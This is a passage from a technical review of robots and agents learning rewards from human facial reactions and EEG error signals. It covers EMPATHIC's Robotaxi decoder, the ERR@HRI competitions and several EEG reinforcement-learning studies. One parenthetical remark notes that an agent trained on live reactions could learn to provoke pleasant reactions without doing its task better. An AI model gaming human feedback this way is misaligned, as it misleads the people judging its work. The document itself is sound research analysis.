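The gesture term, which doesn't depend on the reward, measures the distance between the network's predictions $o$ and the annotations $a$ made by the two researchers who labeled the videos. It has a weight $\lambda_2$ of 1. For each of the 13 frames, $a$ contains ten yes-or-no annotations, which appear to be the seven gestures plus whether the observer's general reaction was positive, negative or neutral. The network has to predict all 130 values as well as the reward. A single reward label gives the network little guidance about which of its 1,157 inputs matter, and the annotations help train it to recognize nods and frowns instead of accidental features of the video. Cui and colleagues' first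 successful decoder came from an attempt that used the annotations as the only labels. The finished decoder doesn't need annotations when it runs.

### Splitting 51 episodes

Cui and colleagues chose the network's size, its reaction window and several other settings by random search. With enough attempts, some combination will look good on a small set of videos by luck, so they set aside one randomly chosen episode from each of the 17 people and used those episodes only for the final evaluation.

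The researchers used the other 34 episodes to train the network, decide when to stop training, and compare settings. They made 17 splits, one for each person. In each split, they used one episode from that person to evaluate the settings, half an episode from every person (8.5 in total) to decide when to stop, and the remaining 24.5 episodes for training. They kept the settings with the lowest average error across the 17 splits, then trained the final network on 25.5 episodes and used the other 8.5 to decide when to stop.

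Splitting the data by episodes or half-episodes is safer than assigning events at random. Two events a second apart share most of their video, so if one were in the training set and the other in the evaluation set, the network could score well by recognizing the footage.

All 17 held-out episodes come from people who are also in the training set, so the network can learn how each person frowns in that room and at that distance from the camera. It would not have this advantage with a stranger. Recognizing a person doesn't reveal the label, since every observer saw both good and bad events.

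### Ranking the rewards

Cui and colleagues evaluated the decoder on the same task as in the human proxy test, which was to rank the three objects by reward after one episode. There are six possible rankings. The system starts by giving each a probability of 1/6, then updates these probabilities after every event:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m)$$

Here $m$ is a ranking, $q$ is the event and $x$ is the observer's reaction. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock, and the decoder gives probabilities of 0.2 to +6, 0.35 to −1 and 0.45 to −5. The system multiplies the probability of each ranking by 0.2 if roadblocks earn +6 in it, by 0.35 if they earn −1 and by 0.45 if they earn −5, with two rankings in each case. It then rescales the six probabilities to add up to 1. After the last event, it chooses the most probable ranking.

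A decoder can often misjudge single events and still do well on this task. If it tells good from bad correctly 60% of the time and the taxi hits 15 roadblocks, there is about a 79% chance that most of its 15 judgments will be correct. This assumes its mistakes are independent, which isn't quite true if the windows overlap or if an observer always smiles at crashes.

Because training involves chance, Cui and colleagues trained the network four times and averaged its scores. On the 17 held-out episodes, it ranked the rewards significantly better than random guessing, both with the gesture term (p = .0024) and without it (p = .0207). They didn't test the difference between the two versions, so the smaller p-value is weak evidence that the gesture annotations helped. The result without the gesture term shows that a decoder can beat guessing without hand-labeled gestures, which makes the method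 much less work to repeat.

The p-values also don't measure how good the rankings were, and scores varied widely between people. In another test, Cui and colleagues trained the decoder on the episodes they had not watched and tested it on the ones they had. With a few exceptions, it did badly on the observers whom the human proxies had also found difficult, so some of its errors may come from faces that reveal little. A better network might not correct those errors.

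### What the ablations cover

To find out which parts of the decoder mattered, Cui and colleagues trained versions without the gesture term, without the head movements and without the facial measurements, searching for good settings separately for each. The full version's error was lowest on average and varied least across the 17 splits. They plot these errors as curves but don't test whether the differences are significant. They also didn't remove the good-or-bad term, the Fourier transform or max pooling, so how much each contributes is unknown.

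The large network that failed to learn from raw video combined ResNet-18, a standard image network, with an *LSTM*, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps.

Cui and colleagues suspect that the network failed mainly because it was poorly tuned. It was too large for an extensive search of its settings, so they had to adjust them by hand. They add that they may not have had enough data. Poor tuning fits the results better, because a large network with too few examples usually memorizes them and then fails on new ones, but this network did no better than guessing even on its training data. Its failure therefore doesn't show that raw video is the wrong input.

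### Detecting robot errors from new faces

Most later researchers have tried to predict whether a robot made a mistake, rather than how much reward it earned. The best evidence comes from the three ERR@HRI competitions, held yearly since 2024, because their organizers tested every model on people who weren't in the training data.

In the *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, 23 employees talked to a robotic well-being coach, and the models had to detect robot mistakes, user awkwardness, or either one. The organizers still used OpenFace for the face but added measurements of voice and posture. For the *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* in 2025, the input also included the transcribed words. For the 2026 competition, Parreira and colleagues released the raw video.

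Mistakes are rare in conversations, so accuracy can be misleading. On the 2024 test data, a program that never reported a robot mistake would be right about 83% of the time, while the organizers' model was right 71% of the time. A better measure is the *F1 score*, which combines *precision* $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with *recall* $R$, the share of mistakes that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

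*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers, "mistake" and "no mistake". The 2026 competition also used *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive clip than to a randomly chosen negative one.

The table shows the scores of the organizers' baseline models. The last column gives the score of a program that always chooses the more common answer. That score follows from how often each label appears in the test data.

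| Year and target | New people in the test | Baseline model | Always the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, robot mistakes | 5 | Macro F1 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 2024, user awkwardness | 5 | Macro F1 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2024, either | 5 | Macro F1 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 2025, errors from the system's perspective | 5 | F1 0.24 | 0 |
| 2025, errors from the user's perspective | 5 | F1 0.13 | 0 |
| 2026, failure or control video | 9 | Macro F1 0.502 | 0.46 |
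| 2026, outcome the viewer predicted | 6 | AUC 0.564 | 0.5 |

The 2025 scores come from a simulation of continuous use, where false alarms add up. From the system's perspective, the model found about 40% of the errors and raised 163 false alarms in 20 conversations, or about eight per conversation. From the user's perspective, it found 29% and raised 97 false alarms. The organizers report an F1 score of 0.29 from the user's perspective, but 0.13 fits the other figures. For example, a model that found 9 of 31 errors and raised 97 false alarms would have an F1 score of 0.13. The results may also slightly overstate the model's performance, because the organizers adjusted the alarm thresholds after seeing how it did on the test set.

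Some competing teams did better than the baselines. The 2024 winner, *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, used several MiniRocket classifiers, which apply many short, fixed filters to a signal and train a simple model on the outputs. An analysis of the model showed that it relied heavily on who was speaking when, and that posture data made it worse.

That result is less encouraging for reaction decoders than it looks. The robot mistakes in this dataset include interrupting people and failing to answer them, and a record of who spoke when can reveal both without any reaction from the user. The winning model therefore relied partly on the robot's behavior rather than on users' reactions, and that part of its skill would not help in judging a taxi.

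Pramanick and Rossi came third of the three teams that submitted results. They used separate LSTMs for the face, posture and voice, because an awkward expression may come slightly before a change of posture. On their development data, macro F1 for awkwardness was 0.57 with separate LSTMs and 0.46 with a single LSTM for all the signals. On new people, their scores were 0.46 for mistakes, 0.45 for awkwardness and 0.42 for either, close to those of a program that never reported anything. They attribute much of the difficulty to how rare positive examples are, since a model can reduce its loss by nearly always predicting "no".

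In 2025, two teams beat the baseline for both kinds of error. In 2026, three teams beat it in at least one part of the competition. ERR@HRI scheduled that year's final event for October 5. The organizers' papers don't give the winning scores for either year.

Scores look very different when a decoder is tested on people it was trained on. Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025), in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, detected errors from faces with 93.5% accuracy. They trained a separate model for each of 26 people and shuffled each person's data before dividing it into training and test sets, so nearly identical moments could end up in both. They also labeled everything before the robot's first error as "no error" and everything after it as "error". A model could therefore score well by detecting anything that changed during the session, such as how the person was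 sitting. When they trained on reactions to the first error and tested on reactions to later ones, accuracy fell to 74%. They attribute the drop to subtle differences between the reactions, and they acknowledge that they didn't test on new people.

None of these scores is directly comparable with EMPATHIC's result. Cui and colleagues gave their decoder the time of each event, trained it on three rewards that were roughly equally common, and combined many reactions into one ranking. The ERR@HRI models classified short stretches of conversation or single clips, and were tested on people who were not in their training data. A decoder with such low scores might still be able to rank rewards after enough events, but the scores give no reason to expect EMPATHIC's result to hold for people its decoder was not trained on.

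### Pretrained models as readers of reactions

Cui and colleagues may not have had enough data to train an image network from scratch, but researchers can now start with one already trained on millions of pictures. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, researchers at Ghent University compared two general image networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, with two face models. One face model locates 468 points on the face, and the other describes an expression with 52 numbers, much as OpenFace does.

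The researchers applied the networks to 2,600 exchanges with a talking robot. After each exchange, users pressed a button to indicate whether the robot had made a mistake, and they reported one 27% of the time. The networks did barely better than chance on people who weren't in the training data. But they succeeded on a separate set of 139 short internet clips in which people looked either plainly confused or neutral, so the networks could recognize confusion when people expressed it clearly.

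The first stage, which searched each exchange for moments when the face moved, may have been a weakness. The version based on the 52 numbers found only 24 of the 49 moments that the researchers had marked by hand. But human raters, who didn't depend on this stage, also found only about half of the mistakes. The researchers conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. Users may have reacted less visibly because they could report mistakes with a button and had no money at stake.

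*Vision-language models*, which take images and text as input and answer in text, might need no training on reactions. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) preliminarily explores using them for emotion-aware collaboration between people and robots. But a model that names emotions would still need a rule for converting them into reward, and such a rule can easily fail, as the smiles in the Robotaxi videos show.

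No one seems to have published a repeat of EMPATHIC's reward-ranking test with a current model. It would be fairly easy to run, because the videos and rewards already exist. Researchers could show a vision-language model the reaction to each event without showing it the game, ask how likely the event was to be good, and combine the answers into a ranking. The model would need no training on Robotaxi, so they could test it on all 51 episodes instead of 17. Every observer would also be new to the model, unless its pretraining data included the videos.

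## Using decoded reactions to improve an agent

An agent can treat decoded reactions as evidence about the observer's reward function and plan to maximize the most likely one, as in EMPATHIC. Or it can add the decoded signal to its reward and use ordinary reinforcement learning, as in several projects with error-related potentials.

### Inferring the reward function

The Robotaxi agent learns how much each object is worth with the same update over six reward rankings that Cui and colleagues used to test the decoder. Deriving the update shows which assumptions it depends on.

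Suppose the taxi drives onto object $q$ and the observer reacts with $x$. Under ranking $m$, the object has some reward $r$. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the ranking is proportional to its old probability times the probability of seeing that reaction if the ranking were true:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(x \mid r)\,P(m)$$

This step assumes that people react to an object only because of its reward. It also assumes that the taxi's choice of object gives no information about the ranking, which is reasonable because the taxi has no access to the ranking either.

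The decoder gives $P(r \mid x)$, the probability of a reward given a reaction, while the update needs the reverse. Applying Bayes' rule again gives

$$P(x \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(r)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(m \mid q, x) \propto \frac{P(r \mid x)}{P(r)}\,P(m)$$

$P(x)$ drops out because it is the same for every ranking. $P(r)$, the share of training events that had reward $r$, also drops out if the three rewards were equally common in training. The agent can then use the decoder's output directly. Cui and colleagues reach this simpler rule by assuming that the overall mix of reactions would be the same under any ranking, which is true if the taxi hits all three kinds of object equally often.

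Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C, and each of their six possible rankings starts with a probability of 1/6. The taxi hits A, and the decoder assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to rewards of +6, −1 and −5. The taxi then hits B, and the decoder assigns the same rewards probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| A | B | C | Product of the two outputs | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
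| +6 | −5 | −1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.42 |
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.14 |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.08 |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.06 |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.72, and dividing each by 0.72 gives the last column. A is now the best object with probability 0.67. The taxi hasn't touched C, but the probability that C is the best has fallen from 0.33 to 0.22 because the best object is probably A.

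Robotaxi's three rewards were roughly equally common in training, so the simple rule works there. It could fail badly with other training data. Suppose 50% of the training events were worth +6, 30% were worth −1 and 20% were worth −5. For a blank face, a well-trained decoder would return these frequencies. If the taxi hit ten roadblocks in front of an expressionless observer, the simple rule would make the rankings that give roadblocks +6 about 165 times as probable as those that give them −1, since $(0.5/0.3)^{10} \approx 165$. Dividing the decoder's output by the training frequencies gives three equal numbers for a blank face, which leave the agent's belief unchanged.

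After each update, the taxi follows a near-optimal plan for the most probable ranking. In the example, it would seek A and take more care to avoid B than C. If the taxi is wrong about A, it will keep hitting A, and the observer's frowns should soon correct the mistake. Its belief about B and C will change more slowly because it avoids both. In Robotaxi this does little harm, since a taxi that confuses the two penalties still looks for passengers.

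This approach also works fairly well when reactions fade as the agent improves. Once the observer stops smiling at pickups, the decoder's output becomes less informative, but the taxi keeps the belief it has already formed.

The main limitation is that someone has to list the possible reward functions in advance. Ten kinds of object and ten known rewards give 3.6 million possible rankings, and if the sizes of the rewards are unknown, the list is infinite. The update also treats every reaction as new evidence, so a grimace that falls within the reaction windows of two events counts twice.

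### Ten live episodes

Cui and colleagues tested the method with ten new observers, using a single decoder trained on data from the original 17. Each observer watched one episode, in which the taxi updated its belief and changed its plan in response to the observer's face. These were the informal home sessions, without pay or a practice drive.

Nine of the ten taxis earned more than a taxi that moved at random. In seven episodes, the most probable ranking at the end was one that leads to optimal behavior. In three of those, the belief had also settled, with most of the probability on the two rankings that put passengers first. Cui and colleagues measured how settled the belief was with *entropy*, which is 1.79 when all six rankings are equally likely and 0.69 when two share the probability equally. In the worked example, two reactions reduce it only to 1.51. In most of the other episodes,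 a few more reactions might have overturned the belief the taxi was acting on.

In a more detailed account, the same paper reports nine episodes with a positive return, eight of which were significantly better than random. It gives p = .0134 from a binomial test but doesn't state the chance rate the test assumed.

Random movement is a weak comparison, because a taxi with any plan reaches more objects. A stricter comparison is a taxi that picks a ranking at random for each episode and sticks to it. Only two of the six rankings put passengers first, so this taxi would seek passengers a third of the time and would usually lose money otherwise. It would have about a 0.04% chance of making money in nine or more episodes out of ten, and about a 2% chance of ranking passengers first in seven or more. By this standard, the reactions almost certainly helped. It is less clear how much strangers' reactions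 would help, because the observers were the researchers' friends. Cui and colleagues also didn't run episodes in which the taxi received another observer's reactions, which would have been the most direct control.

### Starting from a wrong belief

An agent may start with a belief that some rankings are more likely than others. To test how much this starting belief matters, Cui and colleagues pooled the decoder's outputs from the held-out episodes and fed them to the update in random order, 100 times for each of six starting beliefs. With enough events, the update recovered the true ranking from four of the six.

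In the hardest case, the ranking that swaps the two penalties starts with a probability of 0.9. The other five rankings share the remaining 0.1, so the true one starts at 0.02, and the odds against it are 45 to 1. Picking up passengers doesn't change these odds, because both rankings give passengers +6. Crashes do, but each one provides little evidence because the observers reacted to roadblocks and parked cars in much the same way. If the decoder assigns a probability of 0.40 to the correct penalty and 0.35 to the other after each crash, the odds improve by a factor of 1.14 per crash, and it takes 29 crashes for the true ranking to become the more probable of the two.

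By comparison, seven events involving a passenger or parked car are enough to overturn an equally strong belief in the *reversed* ranking, where passengers are worth −5 and parked cars +6. This assumes the decoder gives 0.45 to the correct reward and 0.25 to its opposite after each event.

During live learning, the swapped penalties would take longer to correct, because a taxi that already seeks passengers rarely crashes. Cui and colleagues also expect live learning to behave differently from this simulation, whose reactions came from people watching a taxi with a fixed policy. They recommend starting with equal probabilities unless there is good reason not to. They note that giving more weight to the decoder's output speeds up the inference. For instance, squaring every output would cut the 29 crashes to 15 but make each misread face count for more.

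### Adding brain signals to the reward

The second approach doesn't need a list of possible reward functions. In *Aligning Humans and Robots*, Kim and colleagues decode error-related potentials (ErrPs) from EEG and convert the decoder's probability of an error, $p$, directly into a reward:

$$r^{\text{ErrP}} = 1 - p$$

An action earns 0.1 if the decoder assigns it a 90% probability of being an error, and 0.8 if that probability is 20%. This number is combined with the task's own reward.

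The agent was a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of reward. The *sparse* reward depended only on success and collisions. The *dense* reward also depended on how closely the arm followed an ideal path, which someone had to design by hand. The third added the EEG signal to the sparse reward. The arm trained for 150,000 steps under each reward with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, so a misread brain signal may affect training many times.

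In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG signal, 54% with the dense reward and 0% with the sparse reward. Kim and colleagues call the EEG and dense-reward results comparable, though 15 percentage points is a large gap. Results also varied so much between runs that the standard deviations were about as large as the averages.

The arm's paths improved less. *Path efficiency*, which compares the length of the ideal path with that of the path the arm took, was 0.59 with the EEG signal, 0.60 with the sparse reward and 0.74 with the dense reward. The arm did stay somewhat closer to the ideal path when trained with EEG than with the sparse reward. Kim and colleagues explain the low efficiency by saying they aimed to follow people's preferences, such as keeping clear of obstacles, rather than to take the shortest path. That explanation doesn't work here, because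 the people whose EEG they used never saw these obstacles.

### Nobody was watching the arm

The EEG came from the public recordings of 12 people watching a different robot. While the simulated arm trained, software replayed pieces of these recordings to the decoder. Because nobody saw the arm, the recordings contain no reactions to what it did.

The result therefore depends on how the software chose which piece of EEG to play after each action. The paper says that a "streaming ring buffer" supplied "time-aligned epochs" (short segments of EEG), but it gives no rule for matching these epochs to the arm's actions, which leaves two main possibilities.

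The software may have played the recordings in order, whatever the arm did. If so, the signal contained no information about the arm, and a collision would have earned the same bonus on average as a perfect grasp. The decoder could only have added noise and a constant to the reward. These can affect learning by changing how much the arm explores, but any improvement would not have come from human judgment.

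Alternatively, the software may have played an epoch recorded after a robot error whenever the arm did something wrong, and one recorded after a correct action otherwise. The simulator would then have needed its own rule for what counted as wrong. Suppose the decoder assigns an average error probability of 0.7 to epochs recorded after an error and 0.3 to the rest. The arm would receive an average reward of 0.3 for a bad step and 0.7 for a good one, so it would be learning from the simulator's rule, with noise added by the decoder's mistakes.

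The second possibility fits the results better. Kim and colleagues report that the arm generally did better with the EEG of people whose ErrPs were easier to decode, which shouldn't happen if the epochs were unrelated to the arm's behavior. If so, the experiment shows that a robot arm can learn from feedback with the error rate of a real EEG decoder. That is useful, but the software already had to know which actions were bad, which is the information a reaction decoder is supposed to provide. A run with the same epochs in shuffled order would have helped to separate the two possibilities, but the paper doesn't report one.

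Replay also avoids the question of how long a person would have to watch. Each epoch lasts two seconds, so a separate epoch for each of the 150,000 steps would require 83 hours of EEG. The experiment must have reused epochs many times or given feedback on only some steps. And replayed people never get bored, come to expect success or stop noticing small errors, all of which could weaken the signal in a real session. (Nor can the arm learn to provoke pleasant reactions without doing the task better, which is a risk when people are watching.)

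### How much weight to give the signal

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the weight $\alpha$ of the EEG signal in a similar obstacle task. They also centered the signal, so that likely errors now *cost* reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

Here $r_{\text{env}}$ is the sparse reward from the task. The arm trained for 250,000 steps.

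| Weight $\alpha$ | Success rate | Path efficiency | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 0.64 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 1.86 |

A weight of 0.3 gave the highest success rate, and 0.5 did worse than using no EEG. The researchers suspect that a large weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious. Centering the signal may contribute to this. With a weight of 0.5, an arm that hovers harmlessly receives 0.1 per step, or 100 over 1,000 steps, if the decoder's error probability averages 0.3. A larger weight reduces what the arm gains by risking a collision to finish the task.

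The table doesn't establish 0.3 as the best weight, however. The standard deviations of the success rates are between 0.32 and 0.45. Even if each figure is an average over 60 runs (12 people and five random starts), its standard error is about 0.05, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0.3 from 0.1 or 0.2. The evidence that 0.5 is too high is stronger. The paper also claims that small to moderate weights reduce collisions, but of these, only 0.3 has fewer collisions in the table than the sparse reward, and only slightly fewer.

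The earlier paper compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and found 0.7 the best. The change in the formula doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. For any given weight, replacing $1-p$ with $0.5-p$ lowers the reward of every step by the same amount and leaves the difference between a good and a bad action unchanged. The longer training may matter, since even the sparse reward now led to some success, or the disagreement may be due to chance. Anyone using this method would have to find the right weight for their own task, which is awkward when each attempt requires a person.

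The two papers also do not provide independent evidence about people, because both use recordings of the same 12 participants. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, presents the first paper's experiment again, with the same table of results and much of the same text. Together, the three publications contain one set of human data and two sets of simulations.

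### Robots that learned from live EEG

The robots in live experiments had much less to learn. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, participants used hand gestures to tell a robot arm to move left, right or forward. The arm had to learn which action each gesture called for, and ErrPs were its only source of reward while it interacted with people. Seven people worked with a simulated arm and seven with a real one, including two who did both.

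The arm chose a single action after each gesture, and the action's reward depended only on the person's response to it, which avoided most of the difficulty of credit assignment. The researchers still didn't know exactly when a person would notice a wrong movement, so they classified two overlapping windows of EEG, one starting 0.1 seconds before the movement and the other as it began. The arm received a reward of 1 if neither window contained an ErrP, and 0 otherwise.

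This rule misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Suppose each window misses 20% of errors and raises a false alarm after 10% of correct actions. If the windows were independent, the rule would miss 4% of errors and raise false alarms after 19% of correct actions. But the windows share most of their data, so both effects are smaller.

Missed errors harm this kind of learner more than false alarms do. If a correct action has succeeded ten times but triggered two false alarms, its average reward is still 0.8, well above that of the alternatives. A wrong action whose first error goes undetected has an average reward of 1, so the arm will probably try it again.

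The average of the decoder's accuracy on errors and its accuracy on correct actions was 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one. The simulated arm made an average of 9.6 mistakes in 90 actions, compared with about 60 if it had guessed. The real arm made an average of 4.9 in 60, compared with about 40. The simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

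Before each session, the researchers trained the algorithm on another person's gestures, using three examples of each and perfect simulated feedback. This pretraining contributed to the low total of mistakes, so the decrease in mistakes during the session is better evidence of learning from EEG. One participant also repeated the task without pretraining, and the learning remained stable. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2020), in *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning*, later investigated the same question by comparing robots that started with and without prior knowledge.

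The real arm made more mistakes when the decoder missed more errors (r = −0.90 between the share of errors detected and the number of mistakes). But this correlation depends on two participants, who account for all six missed errors. The arm's mistakes could also have partly caused the decoder's misses, since people may respond less strongly to errors once they come to expect them.

Agents also improved in other live experiments. The review *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes a system by Roset and colleagues that learned to tell from brain signals whether a person wanted to open or close their hand, using ErrPs as feedback. Over four sessions on different days, its accuracy rose from chance to nearly the error detector's accuracy of 68.8% for people without spinal cord injuries and 64.2% for people with them. Achanccaray and colleagues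 review an experiment in which people guessed from a humanoid robot's gaze which of three objects it had chosen. When the robot adapted its behavior using ErrPs, the results improved by about 34% to 57%. All 13 studies in that review took place in laboratories.

In these tasks the system had only two or three options, so a few dozen reactions could make a difference. An arm that has to learn continuous movements over 150,000 steps can't get feedback on every step from one person.

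### Using reactions only to guide exploration

An agent needs less of a person's time if it models their feedback and then learns without them. In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023) adapted this idea from Akinola and colleagues. A simulated robot arm had to carry a block around a wall to a target, moving in one of six directions at each step.

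Each participant first watched 400 movements, half of them wrong, to train an EEG decoder. They then watched the arm make random movements and gave 1,000 pieces of feedback through the decoder. A small network, similar to TAMER's $\hat{H}$, learned from this feedback to predict which actions the participant would approve of. Finally, the arm trained alone for 8,000 episodes with a sparse reward. Whenever it would normally have tried a random action, it took the one the network recommended instead. It used these recommendations less and less, and stopped after 125,000 steps.

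The decoded reactions are never part of the reward here. Bad advice can waste time, but once the advice ends, only the task's own reward shapes the arm's behavior. The drawback is that the task must have its own reward, even if the arm rarely earns it.

Three people gave feedback by EEG and three by keyboard. Vukelić and colleagues scored the arm by its success rate, reduced for paths that were longer than necessary. It scored 0.23 with the sparse reward alone and between 0.62 and 0.65 with accurate key presses. The EEG results are harder to interpret:

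| Participant | Decoder's AUC | Arm's score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The arm did best with the decoder closest to chance. That decoder may have been better than its AUC suggests, because the researchers tested it on only 60 movements, which gives the AUC a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Noise in the feedback also matters less in this method, since the network learns from 1,000 labels and random mistakes partly cancel out. When the researchers reversed 30% of the key presses, the arm scored higher than before for two of the three participants.

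But the advice might also help for reasons unrelated to the participants' judgment. An arm that keeps moving in one direction covers more ground than one that changes direction at random, so even an arbitrary set of recommendations could help it find the target. Training the network on shuffled labels would test this.

A path-planning algorithm had calculated the shortest route, and a green arrow showed participants the correct direction before each movement. The arrow gave the decoder a clear right answer to train on, but it also meant that participants were largely passing on information the software already had.

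## Moving the decoder to a new task

A reaction decoder is more likely to work on a new task if it learned mostly about how people react, rather than about the training task.

### From taxis to cans

Fourteen of the 17 Robotaxi observers also watched a real robot arm sort rubbish on a table. Cui and colleagues defined the reward as +2 for putting an aluminum can in the recycling bin, −1 for putting anything else there, and 0 otherwise. Observers gained or lost the same number of dollars. The researchers had guided the arm by hand through eight trajectories, which it then replayed. They discarded any replay that went noticeably wrong, such as when the gripper failed to grasp an object. Each trajectory lasted less than 20 seconds. Every observer watched seven of them, so about 12 people saw each one.

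The Robotaxi decoder's three outputs stood for rewards of +6, −1 and −5, which don't match the rewards for sorting. To use it on these recordings, Cui and colleagues removed the three-way class term from the loss and kept only the good-or-bad output, which they call a *positivity score*.

The reaction window was also too short. The arm received a new command every 25 milliseconds, but an observer presumably reacts to something larger, such as the arm picking up a bottle and carrying it to the bin. That takes longer than the stretch of video the decoder examines after a Robotaxi event. Cui and colleagues computed a positivity score $p_i$ for every aggregated frame and averaged over all $N$ frames of the trajectory:

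$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

They justify the average by treating the whole trajectory as one long action and assuming that all the reactions to it come from a single hidden opinion held by the observer. This is a strong assumption, because they themselves split each trajectory into reaching, grasping, transferring, placing and retracting, and some trajectories mix good and bad parts. For example, a trajectory can include mistakenly reaching for a bottle and then correctly backing away from it.

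Averaging also shrinks the differences between trajectories. Suppose a blank face scores 0.08 and a pleased one 0.50. If an observer looks pleased for 3 seconds of an 18-second trajectory and blank for the rest, the average is only 0.15. Most frames come from uneventful moments, which were absent from the decoder's training data, so a large part of each score is whatever the network happens to output for a face that isn't reacting.

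The table gives the average over all observers for each trajectory, named after the objects involved.

| Rank | Trajectory | Mean positivity score | Gap to the next score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottle (red), followed by a can | 0.163 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Can (Waterloo) | 0.156 | 0.018 |
| 3 | Can (white) | 0.138 | 0.031 |
| 4 | Bottle (red) | 0.107 | 0.010 |
| 5 | Box (brown) | 0.097 | 0.010 |
| 6 | Can (yellow) | 0.087 | 0.014 |
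| 7 | Box (green) | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| 8 | Box (white) | 0.045 | – |

These scores put the trajectories in much the same order as their returns did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.70 (p = .034). Several trajectories had the same return, so many of the 28 pairs have no correct order. If Cui and colleagues used the standard correction for ties, a tau of 0.70 means that 19 pairs were in the right order and 2 in the wrong one. The yellow can's place below a bottle and a box isn't necessarily an error, because some trajectories ended with nothing in the bin and earned 0.

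The trajectory in which the arm dealt with a bottle before a can scored highest, but only 0.007 above the next. That gap is far too small to support the explanation that observers react to prediction error, and so are more pleased by a robot that recovers from an apparent mistake than by one that goes straight for the can.

### An order without a threshold

The eight positivity scores rank the trajectories but don't indicate which were good. All eight are below 0.5, so a robot that treated them as probabilities and used 0.5 as its threshold would reject every trajectory, including the ones that recycled a can. A threshold of 0.12 would separate the top three from the rest, but a designer could only find that number by looking at the results.

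A decoder may still rank reactions correctly in a new task even when its threshold for separating good events from bad no longer works. One reason is that what a reaction indicates depends on how common good events are, as with the frowns in the earlier example. In Robotaxi about one event in three was good, so the odds of a good event were 0.5 before anyone reacted. In a task where 80% of events are good, those odds are 4. Even if people react to good and bad events in exactly the same way, the odds after a reaction should be eight times as high as the decoder's output implies. A score of 0.20, for example, implies odds of 0.25, but in the new task the odds should be 2, which is a probability of 0.67. A score of 0.10 should correspond to a probability of 0.47. The reactions stay in the same order, but the score at which good and bad are equally likely falls from 0.50 to 0.11.

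A robot could still use such scores to choose the best of several candidate trajectories if someone watched each one, but not to decide whether the best candidate was good enough. Cui and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores, so the experiment does not show whether a robot could learn the sorting task from them.

The statistical evidence comes from eight trajectories, all of one short task. The ranking also combines about a dozen people's reactions to each trajectory, so it is little evidence of how well a robot could rank its options by watching one owner.

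### Known and new people, old and new tasks

All 14 observers had also supplied training data. Cui and colleagues tested three of the four possible combinations of person and task:

| | Same task (Robotaxi) | New task (sorting cans) |
|---|---|---|
| **Known person** | 17 held-out episodes: ranked the rewards better than guessing (p = .0024) | 14 people: pooled ranking of trajectories, tau = 0.70 |
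| **New person** | 10 live sessions: 7 ended with a ranking that leads to optimal behavior | Not tested |

The empty cell is the case that matters most for a robot sold to strangers. The partial successes in the two neighboring cells don't establish that a decoder would work there. In the sorting task, the network already had examples of how each observer looks when pleased or annoyed, which may have compensated for the unfamiliar timing. It would have no such examples for a stranger. The tested cells also use different measures of success, and the live observers were unpaid friends of the researchers.

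Cui and colleagues could use their existing recordings to run the missing test, of a decoder on a new person and a new task at once. They would train the decoder on 16 people's Robotaxi episodes, test it on the 17th person's sorting episodes, and repeat this with each of the 14 people who watched both tasks as the test person.

### One game to another with EEG

Researchers have tested transfer between tasks more thoroughly with error-related potentials (ErrPs). There is some reason to expect transfer, because ErrPs follow errors that people see, hear or feel. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Xu, Agarwal and colleagues argue from this that the brain has a general system for processing errors, and that a decoder trained on one game should work on another "as-is".

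Five people watched a program play three games, in which it made a move every 1.5 seconds. In *Wobble*, a cursor moves left or right along a row of 20 squares towards a target no more than three squares away. In *Catch*, an egg falls one square at a time while a cart below moves to catch it. In *Maze*, the program moves in four directions through a 10 by 10 grid to a fixed target. The decoder used 0.8 seconds of EEG for each move.

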